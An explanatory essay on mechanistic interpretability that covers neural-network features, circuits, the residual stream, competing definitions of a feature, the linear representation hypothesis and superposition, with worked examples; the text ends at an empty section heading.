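# What a feature is in a neural network, and how features relate to circuits

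## What a layer stores and what the weights do

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training gradually changes these constants until the function gives good outputs on example data. Engineers choose the architecture and the data, but nobody writes down the steps the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to recover those steps by examining the network's internals.

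*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) separates the study of features, which concerns what information a network's internal activity encodes, from the study of circuits, which concerns how the network extracts that information and uses it to produce a particular behaviour. For example, a language model that receives the word "dog" may encode properties such as "animal" and "pet", but we could know this without knowing which later computations depend on those properties. The word "feature" has no agreed definition, but in its loosest sense it means a hypothesised unit of what the network itself represents.

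### Vectors, directions and weights

A network processes an input in stages called layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers, the activation vector for that input. A list of *d* numbers marks a point in a *d*-dimensional space, which is why researchers talk about directions. A direction is a fixed vector *v* in that space. The dot product *v · x*, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how far an activation vector *x* extends along *v*. If the dot product is zero, *x* has no component along *v*, and the two vectors are orthogonal (at right angles).

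Weights turn one activation vector into the next. In the simplest kind of layer, the network multiplies *x* by a weight matrix *W*, adds a constant vector *b*, and applies a nonlinear function σ to each entry separately:

h = σ(Wx + b)

A common choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of *h* is the output of one neuron. Row *i* of the matrix holds the incoming weights of neuron *i*, so before the nonlinearity, the neuron takes the dot product of that row with the activation vector and adds a constant.

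Researchers often describe this arithmetic as reading and writing. The plainest case is a matrix of rank one, which is the outer product of two vectors, *uvᵀ*. Multiplying it by *x* gives

(uvᵀ)x = (v · x)u

The matrix *uv*ᵀ multiplies *u* by how far *x* extends along the unit vector *v*, which is the dot product of *v* and *x*. For example, let *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *u* = (2, −1, 0). If *x* = (5, 0), the dot product is 3 and the output is (6, −3, 0). If *x* = (4, −3), which has the same length, the dot product is 0 and the output is (0, 0, 0). Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one matrices like this one, usually in many different ways.

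*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) explains why a network does not use all of its weights on every input. When the activation vector is orthogonal to every direction that some part of the weights reads, that part outputs zero and has no effect on later computation. A ReLU neuron also outputs zero when its input is negative.

### The transformer and its residual stream

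Most current language models are transformers, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this architecture as the field's primary subject of study. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a starting vector for each token in a table. From then on every token position has its own activation vector, and each layer changes that vector only by adding something to it. This running sum is the residual stream. A layer has two parts, an attention block and an MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron), so after two layers the vector at a given position is

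h₂ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂

where *h₀* is the token's starting vector, *a₁* and *a₂* are the outputs of the attention blocks, and *m₁* and *m₂* are the outputs of the MLP blocks. After the last layer an "unembedding" matrix turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores give the model's prediction of the next token. Real transformers also rescale the vector before each block. Researchers usually leave that step out of the equations, because neighbouring weights can absorb most of it.

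Attention blocks move information between token positions. Each block contains several heads that work in parallel. For position *i*, a head computes a set of proportions *Aᵢⱼ* over the positions *j* up to and including *i*, by comparing a "query" vector from position *i* with a "key" vector from position *j*. It then adds this vector to the stream at position *i*:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ O V xⱼ

The matrix *V* reads from the stream at position *j*, and the matrix *O* writes to the stream at position *i*. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that the attention proportions determine where the information comes from, while the product *OV* separately determines what information the head moves and in which direction the head writes it.

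An MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream vector *h* by one matrix, applies a nonlinearity σ, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the width of the stream. Each neuron *i* has a read direction *rᵢ* (its row in the first matrix) and a write direction *wᵢ* (its column in the second). Its value is σ(*rᵢ* · *h* + *bᵢ*), where *bᵢ* is its bias, and it adds that value times *wᵢ* to the stream. Newer models such as Llama 3 use gated MLP blocks, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream but still has a single write direction.

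The residual stream does no processing. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel, or as a kind of memory, because what one layer writes stays there unless another layer cancels it. They saw signs that some neurons do this cancelling. The read and write directions of these neurons are nearly opposite, so each neuron detects a component of the stream and subtracts it.

Space in this memory is scarce. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the stream therefore carries the output of about 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, and about the same number of neurons in later layers read from it.

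Because every contribution adds to the sum, a component can directly affect another one many layers later. If an earlier neuron writes along *w* and a later one reads along *r*, the dot product *r · w* gives the strength of the direct connection. Elhage and colleagues call such products "virtual weights". Anyone with the weight matrices can compute them, although the network does not store them.

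### Which coordinates mean something

Whether it makes sense to ask what each entry of an activation vector stands for depends on where the vector is in the network. In the hidden part of an MLP block, the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately, which makes those coordinates different from all other directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls this a privileged basis and reserves the word "neuron" for coordinates of this kind. By design, the residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the output of every matrix that writes to the stream and apply the opposite rotation in every matrix that reads from it, and the network would produce identical outputs even though the stream's coordinates were entirely different.

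In trained networks, however, a few stream coordinates can stand out from the rest. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined a 200-million-parameter model whose stream had 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of them took extreme values. If the coordinates were arbitrary, large values should have spread out over many of them. The researchers then trained versions of the model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers. The extreme values disappeared from the stream and the models performed as well as the original, so a transformer evidently does not need special stream coordinates to work. The provisional explanation is that the extreme values come from Adam, the algorithm that updates the weights during training, because it scales its updates one coordinate at a time.

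A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons, but often they still do not. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Images optimised to excite the neuron show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no visible property in common. Such neurons also make the weights hard to interpret. If two connected neurons each respond to five unrelated things, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

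One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than the layer has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal. This causes interference, because measuring one feature along its direction also picks up a little of every other active feature. Small networks trained on artificial data do this, and the number of features a layer can represent this way depends on geometry. Barez and colleagues still consider superposition a hypothesis for large language models, partly because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

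### The comparison with a compiled program

In June 2022 Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared the study of networks with a familiar job in software. A programmer who has only the compiled binary of a program, and no source code, can often still work out what it does. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, had already likened weights to assembly instructions and neurons to registers that need names. Olah's version matches the two sides more fully:

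| Compiled program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary file | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory while the program runs | Activation vectors |
| Variable, or location in memory | Neuron or feature direction |

Nobody can understand a large network by trying every possible input, because the number of inputs grows exponentially with their dimension. An operating system also has too many possible inputs to try, but engineers can understand it because its code is a finite description of what it does on every input. A network's weights are also such a description, so studying them offers a way around this problem.

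The weights can't be understood on their own. Olah's example is the statement *y = x + 5*, which tells a reader nothing until they know what *x* and *y* stand for. In the same way, a weight of 0.8 between two units means little until someone has worked out what each unit represents. Someone reverse engineering a program has no variable names and must first decide which stretches of memory make up one variable. Olah therefore considers finding understandable units in the activations to be arguably the central task of the field. A privileged basis is comparable to the division of memory into bytes. Processors operate on whole bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information within a byte, and nonlinearities may encourage networks to keep a feature within a neuron, so a layer full of polysemantic neurons resembles a program with a very strange memory layout.

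A compiled program usually had source code, with variables that a programmer chose, so there is a correct way to divide up its memory even if nobody can find it. A trained network never had source code, so everything built on this comparison depends on the assumption that the network's activations divide into separate variables at all. Olah introduces this as an assumption.

The meaning of a variable also depends on the operations that use it, so researchers can't finish working out the variables before they start on the operations, or the reverse. The comparison raises the questions of what a network stores at a given layer and what the weights do with it.

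### Circuits and ablation

Researchers usually describe what the weights do in terms of circuits. Olah and colleagues defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them in the original network. In InceptionV1, for instance, neurons that detect curves receive strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, and these weights are arranged in the shape of the curve. Later work loosened the definition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 paper on language-model circuits, defines a circuit as a sparse part of the network's computational graph that is responsible for a given behaviour. The nodes may be attention heads, MLP blocks, single neurons or units that a separate method has learned from the activations.

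The "induction circuit", a well-known circuit in language models that Rai and colleagues use as their introductory example, has two attention heads. Suppose the text has already mentioned "Mr Dursley", which the model splits into "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and now reaches "Mr D" again. At each position, a head in an early layer has written into the stream which token came before. At the second "D", a head in a later layer finds the position whose preceding token was "D", which is that of "urs", and raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

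Researchers can also build a circuit by hand. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes one in which an attention head writes a chosen direction wherever a certain token occurs, and a later MLP unit reads that direction and writes another that raises the score of a target word. The model contributes only the stream between them. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) instead starts from the weights of a trained model and maps its connections. It counts two components as connected when the overlap between the part of the stream one writes to and the part the other reads from is far larger than chance would produce.

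A connection in the weights does not show that the network uses it. Researchers check this by ablation, which means replacing a unit's value with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and seeing how the output changes. They can ablate a weight in the same way. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives an example from a one-layer transformer. Among the direct connections from the token "IN" to possible next tokens, the largest favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this connection affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight is misleading even though the units at both ends are ordinary tokens with clear meanings. The note attributes such weights to the narrowness of the stream, which forces many connections to share the same few dimensions. Knowing what the units mean is therefore not enough to understand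 what the network computes, at least if one reads the weights one at a time.

### A layer that encodes coloured shapes

A very small example makes it easier to compare accounts of what a layer stores. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) takes coloured shapes from Thorpe's 1989 discussion of neural codes and uses them to contrast two layers, one with a neuron for every combination of colour and shape, and one with separate neurons for colours and for shapes. The example here is smaller, with a two-dimensional layer whose inputs are objects with one of two colours and one of two shapes.

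Red contributes the vector (1, 0) and blue contributes (−1, 0). Square contributes (0, 1) and circle contributes (0, −1). The layer encodes an object as the sum of the vector for its colour and the vector for its shape:

| | Square (0, 1) | Circle (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Red (1, 0)** | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| **Blue (−1, 0)** | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |

A red square is therefore (1, 1), and a blue circle is (−1, −1). Every object has one of two colours and one of two shapes, so the layer only ever holds four vectors, which lie at the corners of a square centred on the origin. Some of their entries are negative, and a ReLU neuron can't output a negative number, so the two numbers are better thought of as the coordinates of a tiny residual stream.

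## Competing definitions of a feature

The features of the coloured-shapes layer can be listed in more than one way. One list has two properties, colour and shape, which add to give each vector, so a red square is (1, 0) + (0, 1). Another has four objects, each with its own vector, and exactly one is present at a time. A third has an entry for every image the network has processed, like a lookup table. All three lists reproduce everything the layer holds, so inspecting the vectors does not settle which one is right. That depends on what counts as a feature, and published definitions variously refer to the input, human concepts, the vectors a layer stores, or what later layers do with those vectors.

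### Properties of the input

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues find this too broad because it doesn't distinguish features such as "cat" and "car", which different networks reliably form, from "cat + car" and "cat − car", which look like mixtures of features.

Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe an equally broad usage in several sciences, under which an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on. It leaves open what a given state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a piece of texture at once. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) uses a narrower version, in which a feature is a specific pattern in the input data, often a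 highly nonlinear one, that a particular layer encodes.

Elhage and colleagues wrote "Toy Models of Superposition" with another definition in mind, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors appear reliably in capable vision models, so curves count as features. They also hope that a larger network would give a separate neuron to each property that current networks spread over polysemantic neurons, so that these properties would count too.

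Elhage and colleagues call this definition "slightly circular" because it defines what networks represent by what a bigger network would represent, with no independent way to find that out. A large enough network might also have enough neurons to dedicate one to every combination of properties, or even to every training image. They also warn against settling on a definition too early.

Causal representation learning, a neighbouring field, looks behind the input to whatever produced it. It assumes that a fixed set of variables *c*, the latent factors, generated each observation *x* through an unknown function *g*:

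x = g(c)

The aim is to recover the latent factors that generated the data, up to their order and scale. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast this with mechanistic interpretability, where a feature is usually any meaningful piece of information that researchers can extract from activations, with no claim about how the data arose. If someone made pictures of coloured shapes by choosing a colour and then a shape, the latent factors are colour and shape. This answer is definite, but it describes how the pictures were made, and a trained network may not represent the same variables. Joshi and colleagues explain that the factors can't be recovered from the observations without extra assumptions or extra data, such as pairs of examples from before and after a change.

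### Human concepts

A third working definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* describes features as the human-understandable concepts present in the input. This fits the examples that led researchers to talk about features, which people noticed because they could understand them. Elhage and colleagues object that AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on a chemical structure that nobody understands yet. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, add adversarial examples, in which a change too small for people to notice alters a network's answer. On one interpretation, the network is responding to real patterns that people cannot see. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) still defines features as directions in activation space that correspond to interpretable concepts.

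Barez and colleagues define a concept more loosely, as a distinct, reusable unit of information recognisable in different contexts, whether or not it has a human name. They define a feature associated with a concept *c* as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts *c* and is causally relevant to it. They don't specify the kind of structure, so it need not be a single direction. Elsewhere in the survey, however, they describe features as representations of human-interpretable concepts, which reintroduces the requirement that humans can understand the concept.

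Lawrence Chan, a former interpretability researcher, thinks that in practice most people mean something similar by "feature", namely a salient property of the input that the network represents, where manipulating the representation changes the network's behaviour in a sensible way. According to *Representation biases* (2025), many neuroscientists apply a comparable test. They treat a pattern of activity as a representation if they can consistently decode the expected information from it and if intervening on it changes behaviour as expected.

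Passing such a test does not show that a researcher has found the network's own unit. Barez and colleagues use refusal as an example. Researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing requests, but the model may also represent refusal through other structures in other layers.

Detection and manipulation can also come apart. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, imagine a layer that adds to each token's vector *tᵢ* a transformed copy of the previous token's vector:

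tᵢ′ = tᵢ + A tᵢ₋₁

If *v* is the direction for toxic text, the layer now has two such directions, *v* for the current token and *Av* for the previous one. A detector trained only on the harmless last word of each prompt might find *Av* and predict toxic continuations well. But subtracting *Av* could have little effect on the output if the next word depends mostly on *v*. It is unclear which of the two directions should count as the toxicity feature.

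### Structure in the stored vectors

Bereska and Gavves want a definition that does not depend on human understanding, so they define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, meaning units that do not break down into simpler independent factors. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise for features with several dimensions. Such a feature is reducible if it splits into lower-dimensional features that are statistically independent or that never occur together.

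The coloured-shapes layer satisfies both conditions. If the four objects are equally common, colour and shape are independent, so the layer splits into a colour feature and a shape feature. The red square (1, 1) and the blue circle (−1, −1) lie on one diagonal, while the red circle (1, −1) and the blue square (−1, 1) lie on the other. No object has a component along both diagonals, so the layer also splits into two features that never occur together. The definition therefore classifies the two-dimensional whole as reducible but doesn't determine which parts are the features.

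The result also depends on the data. If the network received only red squares and blue circles, colour and shape would always vary together and would count as a single feature, even if the weights were unchanged.

In their own paper, Joshi and colleagues use a much weaker definition, in which a feature is a subspace, such as a line or a plane through the origin. Every line through the origin of the coloured-shapes layer is then a feature, and whether any of them means something is a separate empirical question. They note that other researchers use "feature" for single neurons, directions, elements of a learned dictionary, and nodes in a circuit. They think this variety reflects a real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

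By their account, "feature" now most often means an element of a learned dictionary. A learned dictionary is a large set of vectors, fitted so that each activation vector is close to a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers also call these elements latents, although, unlike latent factors, they need not have generated the data. If every latent is a feature by definition, it makes no sense to ask whether a dictionary has missed the network's features. Yet dictionaries can differ, since, as *Methodological disaster zone* points out, even perfect reconstruction at a fixed level of sparsity does not determine a unique set of latents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) therefore considers latents underdetermined as mechanisms.

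*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses the word "atom" in a stricter sense, for a direction in activation space that has a specific function in the model. It criticizes researchers for often leaving the feature hypothesis vague, which makes it hard to disprove. Requiring a function makes the claim easier to test, but researchers then have to examine the rest of the network as well as the stored vectors.

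### What later layers use

Wattenberg and Viégas find it most helpful to think of a feature as a unit of data that is useful for future computations. Some features describe the input, such as "red area on green background". Others belong to intermediate processing, like the data structures of an ordinary program, and others describe the coming output, such as "reach arm". A single layer may hold all three kinds at once, so a researcher who looks only for patterns in the input may misread a feature that concerns the output.

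Under a stricter definition, features are the computational primitives of the network's algorithm, meaning the basic variables it computes with. The comparison with a compiled program suggests this definition, and Chan reports that interpretability researchers tend to give it when asked what a feature is. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) similarly describes features as the relevant variables in a model's computation, which are generally neither neurons nor parameters. In their view, researchers have to posit features, as physicists posited subatomic particles, and then look for evidence.

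Chan objects that a network may not implement one clean algorithm, and that researchers may fail to find or understand the algorithm even if it does. Chan's example is a small network that does modular addition, whose MLP block has to multiply certain quantities. Chan and colleagues tried every possible input and confirmed that the block multiplies them, but did not explain how it does so. Chan later guessed that the block approximates (*x* + *y*)²/4 and (*x* − *y*)²/4 with straight-line pieces and subtracts the second from the first, which gives *xy*. Further work showed that it instead approximates an integral of trigonometric functions. As far as Chan knows, researchers can definitively call features true primitives only in toy models trained on algorithmic tasks.

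### What it takes to store something

If a feature is an item in a layer's memory, two things have to happen: something writes it and something later reads it. Suppose earlier components write an amount *a* of a direction *u*, where *a* depends on the thing stored. If *u* is orthogonal to every direction that later components read, nothing reads the item. Even a component that does pick up *u* may pass nothing on, as when a ReLU neuron's input stays negative. The reading has to make a difference to some later result. (A network can also behave as if it had knowledge that it does not store as a separate item, and these conditions do not cover that case.)

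Baker and colleagues separate four properties that people tend to conflate when they call a state "useful". A state may carry information, the information may be relevant to a task, it may be in a format that later parts of the system can use, and those parts may actually use it. The signals leaving the retina, for instance, carry information about which object a person is looking at, but a linear readout cannot extract it until further processing puts it into a usable format. Conversely, a state can hold relevant information in a usable format and have no effect on behaviour. A successful readout therefore shows that the state carries the information, but not that the system uses it.

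Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions that Harding proposed in 2023: a representation must carry information, the system must use that information, and the representation must be able to be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates the last condition with a network that compares facial expressions. If its internal state represents "same" when two expressions differ, and it outputs the wrong label, the misrepresentation helps explain the mistake. A definition based only on information cannot count the state as wrong, because the state would mean "same, or a differing pair that also produces this state". *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's conditions apply only relative to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. The paper also leaves out the condition about error.

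### Three test cases

The coloured shapes test whether a definition can choose between several descriptions of the same vectors, while a loop counter tests whether it covers variables that exist only for the network's own processing. A network could apply the same weights ten times to improve an answer, with one direction of its activation vector holding the number of passes so far and one unit stopping the process when the count reaches ten. After the third pass the count is 3 for every input, and it never appears in the output.

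Real networks may contain variables of this kind. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss "ID vectors", which refer to information stored elsewhere without describing it, much as matching cloakroom tags link a coat to its owner.

The remaining case is a regularity in the data that the network does not use. Apollo Research's *activation space interpretability may be doomed* describes a network that receives two numbers and computes a single output. The two numbers always lie on a complicated curve in the data, but the network treats them as independent. Its activations still contain the curve because they are computed from the inputs.

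| A feature is | Coloured shapes | Loop counter | Position on the ignored curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| any function of the input | All three lists count | Only as a constant function | Yes |
| a human-understandable property of the input | Properties and objects both count | No | Only if people can understand the curve |
| what a large enough network gives a neuron | Unclear | No | Only if larger networks learn the curve |
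| a latent factor of the data | Colour and shape, if someone chose them separately | No | Yes, if it generated the data |
| a unit that does not split further | Colour and shape, or the two diagonals | Yes | Yes |
| an element of a learned dictionary | Whatever the dictionary contains | Only if an element matches it | Often, as many short segments |
| a salient property that researchers can manipulate | Properties and objects both count | No, because it is not in the input | Yes |
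| data useful for later computation | Depends on the later layers | Yes | No, if "useful" means "used" |
| a primitive of the network's algorithm | Depends on the later layers | Yes | No |

The coloured shapes show why the later layers matter. Suppose one neuron in the next layer reads along (1, 0) and another reads along (0, 1). They respond to red and to square separately, so the network uses the two properties. Suppose instead that a ReLU neuron reads along (1, 1) and has a bias of −1. It outputs 1 for a red square and 0 for the other three objects, and similar neurons could pick out each of those. A network with these four neurons uses the four objects, although the stored vectors are the same. A network could also contain both kinds of neuron, in which case neither list of features would be complete.

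The curve that the network ignores shows a weakness of the manipulation test. Moving a stored vector along the curve changes the two numbers, and therefore usually the output, so the network appears to use position on the curve. Moving the vector off the curve is more informative. For example, a network that only adds the two numbers will still add them correctly, and no part of it will respond to the vector being off the curve.

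### Chan's spectrum

Chan proposes treating the rival meanings as a spectrum. At one end, features are memorised cases, one for each data point. In the middle, they divide the inputs into groups that the network handles alike. At the other end, they are the true primitives of the network's computation. In Chan's example, a network has to name four kinds of object, which combine two colours and two shapes, in a set of twenty images. The network can be described with twenty features (one per image), four (one per kind of object) or two (colour and shape).

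All of these can be useful. Software testers often divide a program's possible inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then test each group instead of every input. Similarly, if researchers can confirm that a network's internals are similar within each of the four groups and different between them, they have only four cases to check. Features that stand for single memorised facts are also appropriate where the network has memorised those facts, as it probably has with celebrities' birth dates.

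A description that lists cases will probably generalise differently from the network. Suppose the network detects colour and shape separately, and the data contained no blue circles. A description in terms of those two properties predicts how the network will handle its first blue circle, but a list of the three objects seen so far does not.

The choice of features also changes the circuit a researcher draws. Suppose the network outputs one word for the colour and another for the shape, and we count only the connections that promote a correct word. With separate features for red, blue, square and circle, the circuit has four connections. With the four objects as features it has eight, because each object promotes two words, and with twenty images as features it has forty. If the network instead outputs a single name for each object, as in Chan's example, the four objects need only four connections,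 while the properties need eight because each property promotes the names of two objects. When arguments about features become confused, Chan therefore advises asking what the network computes and which components a compact description of that computation would use for the purpose at hand.

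## Features as directions, planes and curves

Most methods for finding features assume that a network stores each feature as a direction in its activation vectors. This assumption is the linear representation hypothesis:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ + r

Here *x* is the activation vector, each *aᵢ* is a unit vector in the fixed direction of feature *i*, and the strength *zᵢ* is how strongly the network detects that feature in the input. The remainder *r* is the part of *x* that the features don't account for. Nearly all the strengths are zero on a typical input. The hypothesis only concerns how the strengths combine to form the activation vector, so a strength may depend on the input in a complicated way, as it would for a feature such as sarcasm.

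The best-known early evidence came from word embeddings, which are vectors that a trained system assigns to words. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

### What "linear" means

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah separates two claims that earlier statements of the hypothesis had run together. One is that every feature has a single dimension. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense: when several are present their vectors add, and a more intense feature has a longer vector in the same direction. Olah considers the second claim much the deeper one. If some features turn out to have several dimensions, most interpretability work needs little change, but if their vectors do not add, researchers have to rethink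 what weights mean. The reason is that a weight matrix *W* acts on a sum one term at a time:

W(z₁a₁ + z₂a₂) = z₁Wa₁ + z₂Wa₂

Researchers can therefore work out what the matrix does to each feature and add up the results.

Storing features by addition does not guarantee that a later layer can read them with a dot product. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls storage by addition linear representation and readability by dot product linear accessibility. A feature is linearly accessible if some vector *b*, called a linear probe, makes *b · x* close to the feature's strength. The probe need not point the same way as the feature, but it must be nearly orthogonal to the directions of the other features. Suppose a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8), which are far from orthogonal. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and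 0 for "happy", so it reads "cat" perfectly.

### The weak form and the strong form

There is good evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis, that networks store some features as directions. Linear probes recover the sentiment of a text, the state of an Othello board, and the latitude and longitude of places. Researchers can also steer a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activation vectors.

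In the strong form, every variable in the network's computation is a direction, so a complete list of directions and their interactions would describe everything the network does. Finding more directions does little to confirm this, since researchers mostly search with tools that can only find directions. A network might also follow a rule, such as how a knight moves in chess, through the combined effect of many weights, with nothing in any layer that represents the rule. The strong form is also hard to refute because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, even a nonlinear representation can be redescribed as a linear one with more exotic features.

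In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) try to make the idea testable by starting from a strict version of the formula. They assume that there is no remainder, that at most *K* features are active on any input, and that the directions are different enough for the strengths to be recoverable from the vector. They prove that if the features occur in enough combinations, the list of directions is essentially unique. No other list can describe every vector exactly with fewer than *K* active features, and any shorter list would sometimes need at least 2*K*. They give the example of someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the pair. The word saves effort when describing the pair, but describing a tree on its own then takes the new word plus another meaning "without the pavement".

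The theorem does not apply to the coloured-shapes layer, so we can't use it to choose between the rival lists of features there. Red and blue point in opposite directions and cancel, so a vector does not determine their strengths.

The theory also predicts that learned dictionaries of increasing size will pick up the most common features first and keep them. Peng and colleagues fitted dictionaries to two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the latents in dictionaries of size 4,096 had a match in every one of five larger dictionaries, the largest with 131,072 latents. This is evidence that many directions don't merely result from the choice of dictionary size. But it covers only the stored vectors, and the strong form also concerns what the network computes with.

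### Why many directions fit in few dimensions

A space of *d* dimensions has room for only *d* mutually orthogonal directions but vastly more that are almost orthogonal. The dot product of two random directions is zero on average and has a typical size of 1/√*d*, which is about 0.016 when *d* is 4,000.

Suppose a layer stores its features along random directions, and *k* features other than feature 1 are active at strength 1. Leaving out the remainder, reading along *a₁* gives

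a₁ · x = z₁ + (the sum of a₁ · aⱼ over the k other active features)

The second term is interference. Its *k* parts have random signs and partly cancel, so their sum has a typical size of √(*k*/*d*). With 40 active features and 4,000 dimensions, this is √0.01, or 0.1. A feature present at strength 1 therefore reads as roughly 1 ± 0.1, and an absent feature as roughly 0 ± 0.1.

A neuron with a threshold of 0.5 would separate the two cases well. The reading for an absent feature would have to be five standard deviations above zero to cross the threshold, which happens about once in 3.5 million readings. Even if the layer stored a million features, it would average less than one false reading per input. With 400 active features, however, the noise rises to 0.32, and more than 50,000 of the million absent features would cross the threshold. A layer can therefore store far more features than it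 has dimensions, but only if few are active at once.

The number of dimensions a layer needs depends on how reliable the readings must be. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) proves that for a given set of *k* active features out of *m*, a width proportional to *k* log *m* is enough with high probability, in line with the estimate above. Garg and colleagues require one fixed set of linear probes to work for *every* combination of *k* features, including combinations whose interference doesn't cancel. If 40 overlaps of typical size all had the same sign, they would add up to 0.63 instead of 0.1. Garg and colleagues prove that a width proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough for this guarantee and that the width cannot be much smaller. A nonlinear decoder that searches for a small set of strengths consistent with the whole vector needs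 only about *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions, but that search takes far more computation than a single neuron can do.

For a fixed *k*, all three results allow the number of features to grow exponentially with the width. They show how many features a layer could hold, but a trained network's directions need not be random, and its features do not switch on independently.

### The toy model of 2022

Whether training would lead a network to store features this way was unclear until Elhage and colleagues tried it for *Toy Models of Superposition*. They invented the features themselves. Each of *n* features was zero with probability *S* and otherwise had a random strength between 0 and 1. A small network had to squeeze the list of strengths *z* into *m* dimensions and then reconstruct it:

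h = Wz

ẑ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column *i* of *W* is the direction that represents feature *i* in the network. The training loss was the squared error, weighted by an importance the researchers assigned to each feature.

One experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without the ReLU, the network always stored the five most important features along orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as most features were active. As the features became sparser, it began to store additional ones in pairs pointing in opposite directions, starting with the less important features. A smaller experiment had five features and two dimensions. The network stored two features when all were dense, four in opposite pairs when each was absent 80% of the time, and all five in a pentagon when each was absent 90% of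 the time.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), uses a worked example to explain why the ReLU matters. Take two features that are each 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0, and store them in one dimension as *h* = *z₁* − *z₂*. ReLU(*h*) recovers the first and ReLU(−*h*) recovers the second, except when both are present and cancel. The expected squared error is 2*p*². If the network instead stores only the first feature and always outputs zero for the second, the error is *p*. For *p* = 0.05, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.005 rather than 0.05, which is ten times smaller. The best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are, so a poor score from a linear probe is weak evidence that a feature is absent.

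Elhage and colleagues also found that as they varied sparsity and importance, the best way to treat an extra feature changed abruptly between dropping it, letting it share a dimension, and giving it its own dimension. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons.

Later theory suggests that these results depend more on the set-up than they first seemed to. Shi and colleagues report that a related model with a quadratic objective tends to form one large block of overlapping directions, whereas the ReLU model forms small polygons and polyhedra. In the quadratic model, overlap helps only if the distribution of feature strengths has heavier tails than a bell curve, as it often does for sparse features. Features that tend to occur together can also help to reconstruct one another, and networks trained on such features arrange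 them in clusters and circles. Other researchers found that some neurons were polysemantic even in networks with room for every feature, because the random starting weights had happened to assign several features to one neuron. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by two conditions that don't involve neurons, namely that the feature directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover the strengths.

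The toy model shows that training can produce superposition when the data consist of sparse, separate features and the task is to reproduce them. It can't show that a language model has such features, because the researchers built them into the toy data. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. The toy model also only had to store features, and computing new ones from overlapping directions is harder.

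### Circles for days and months

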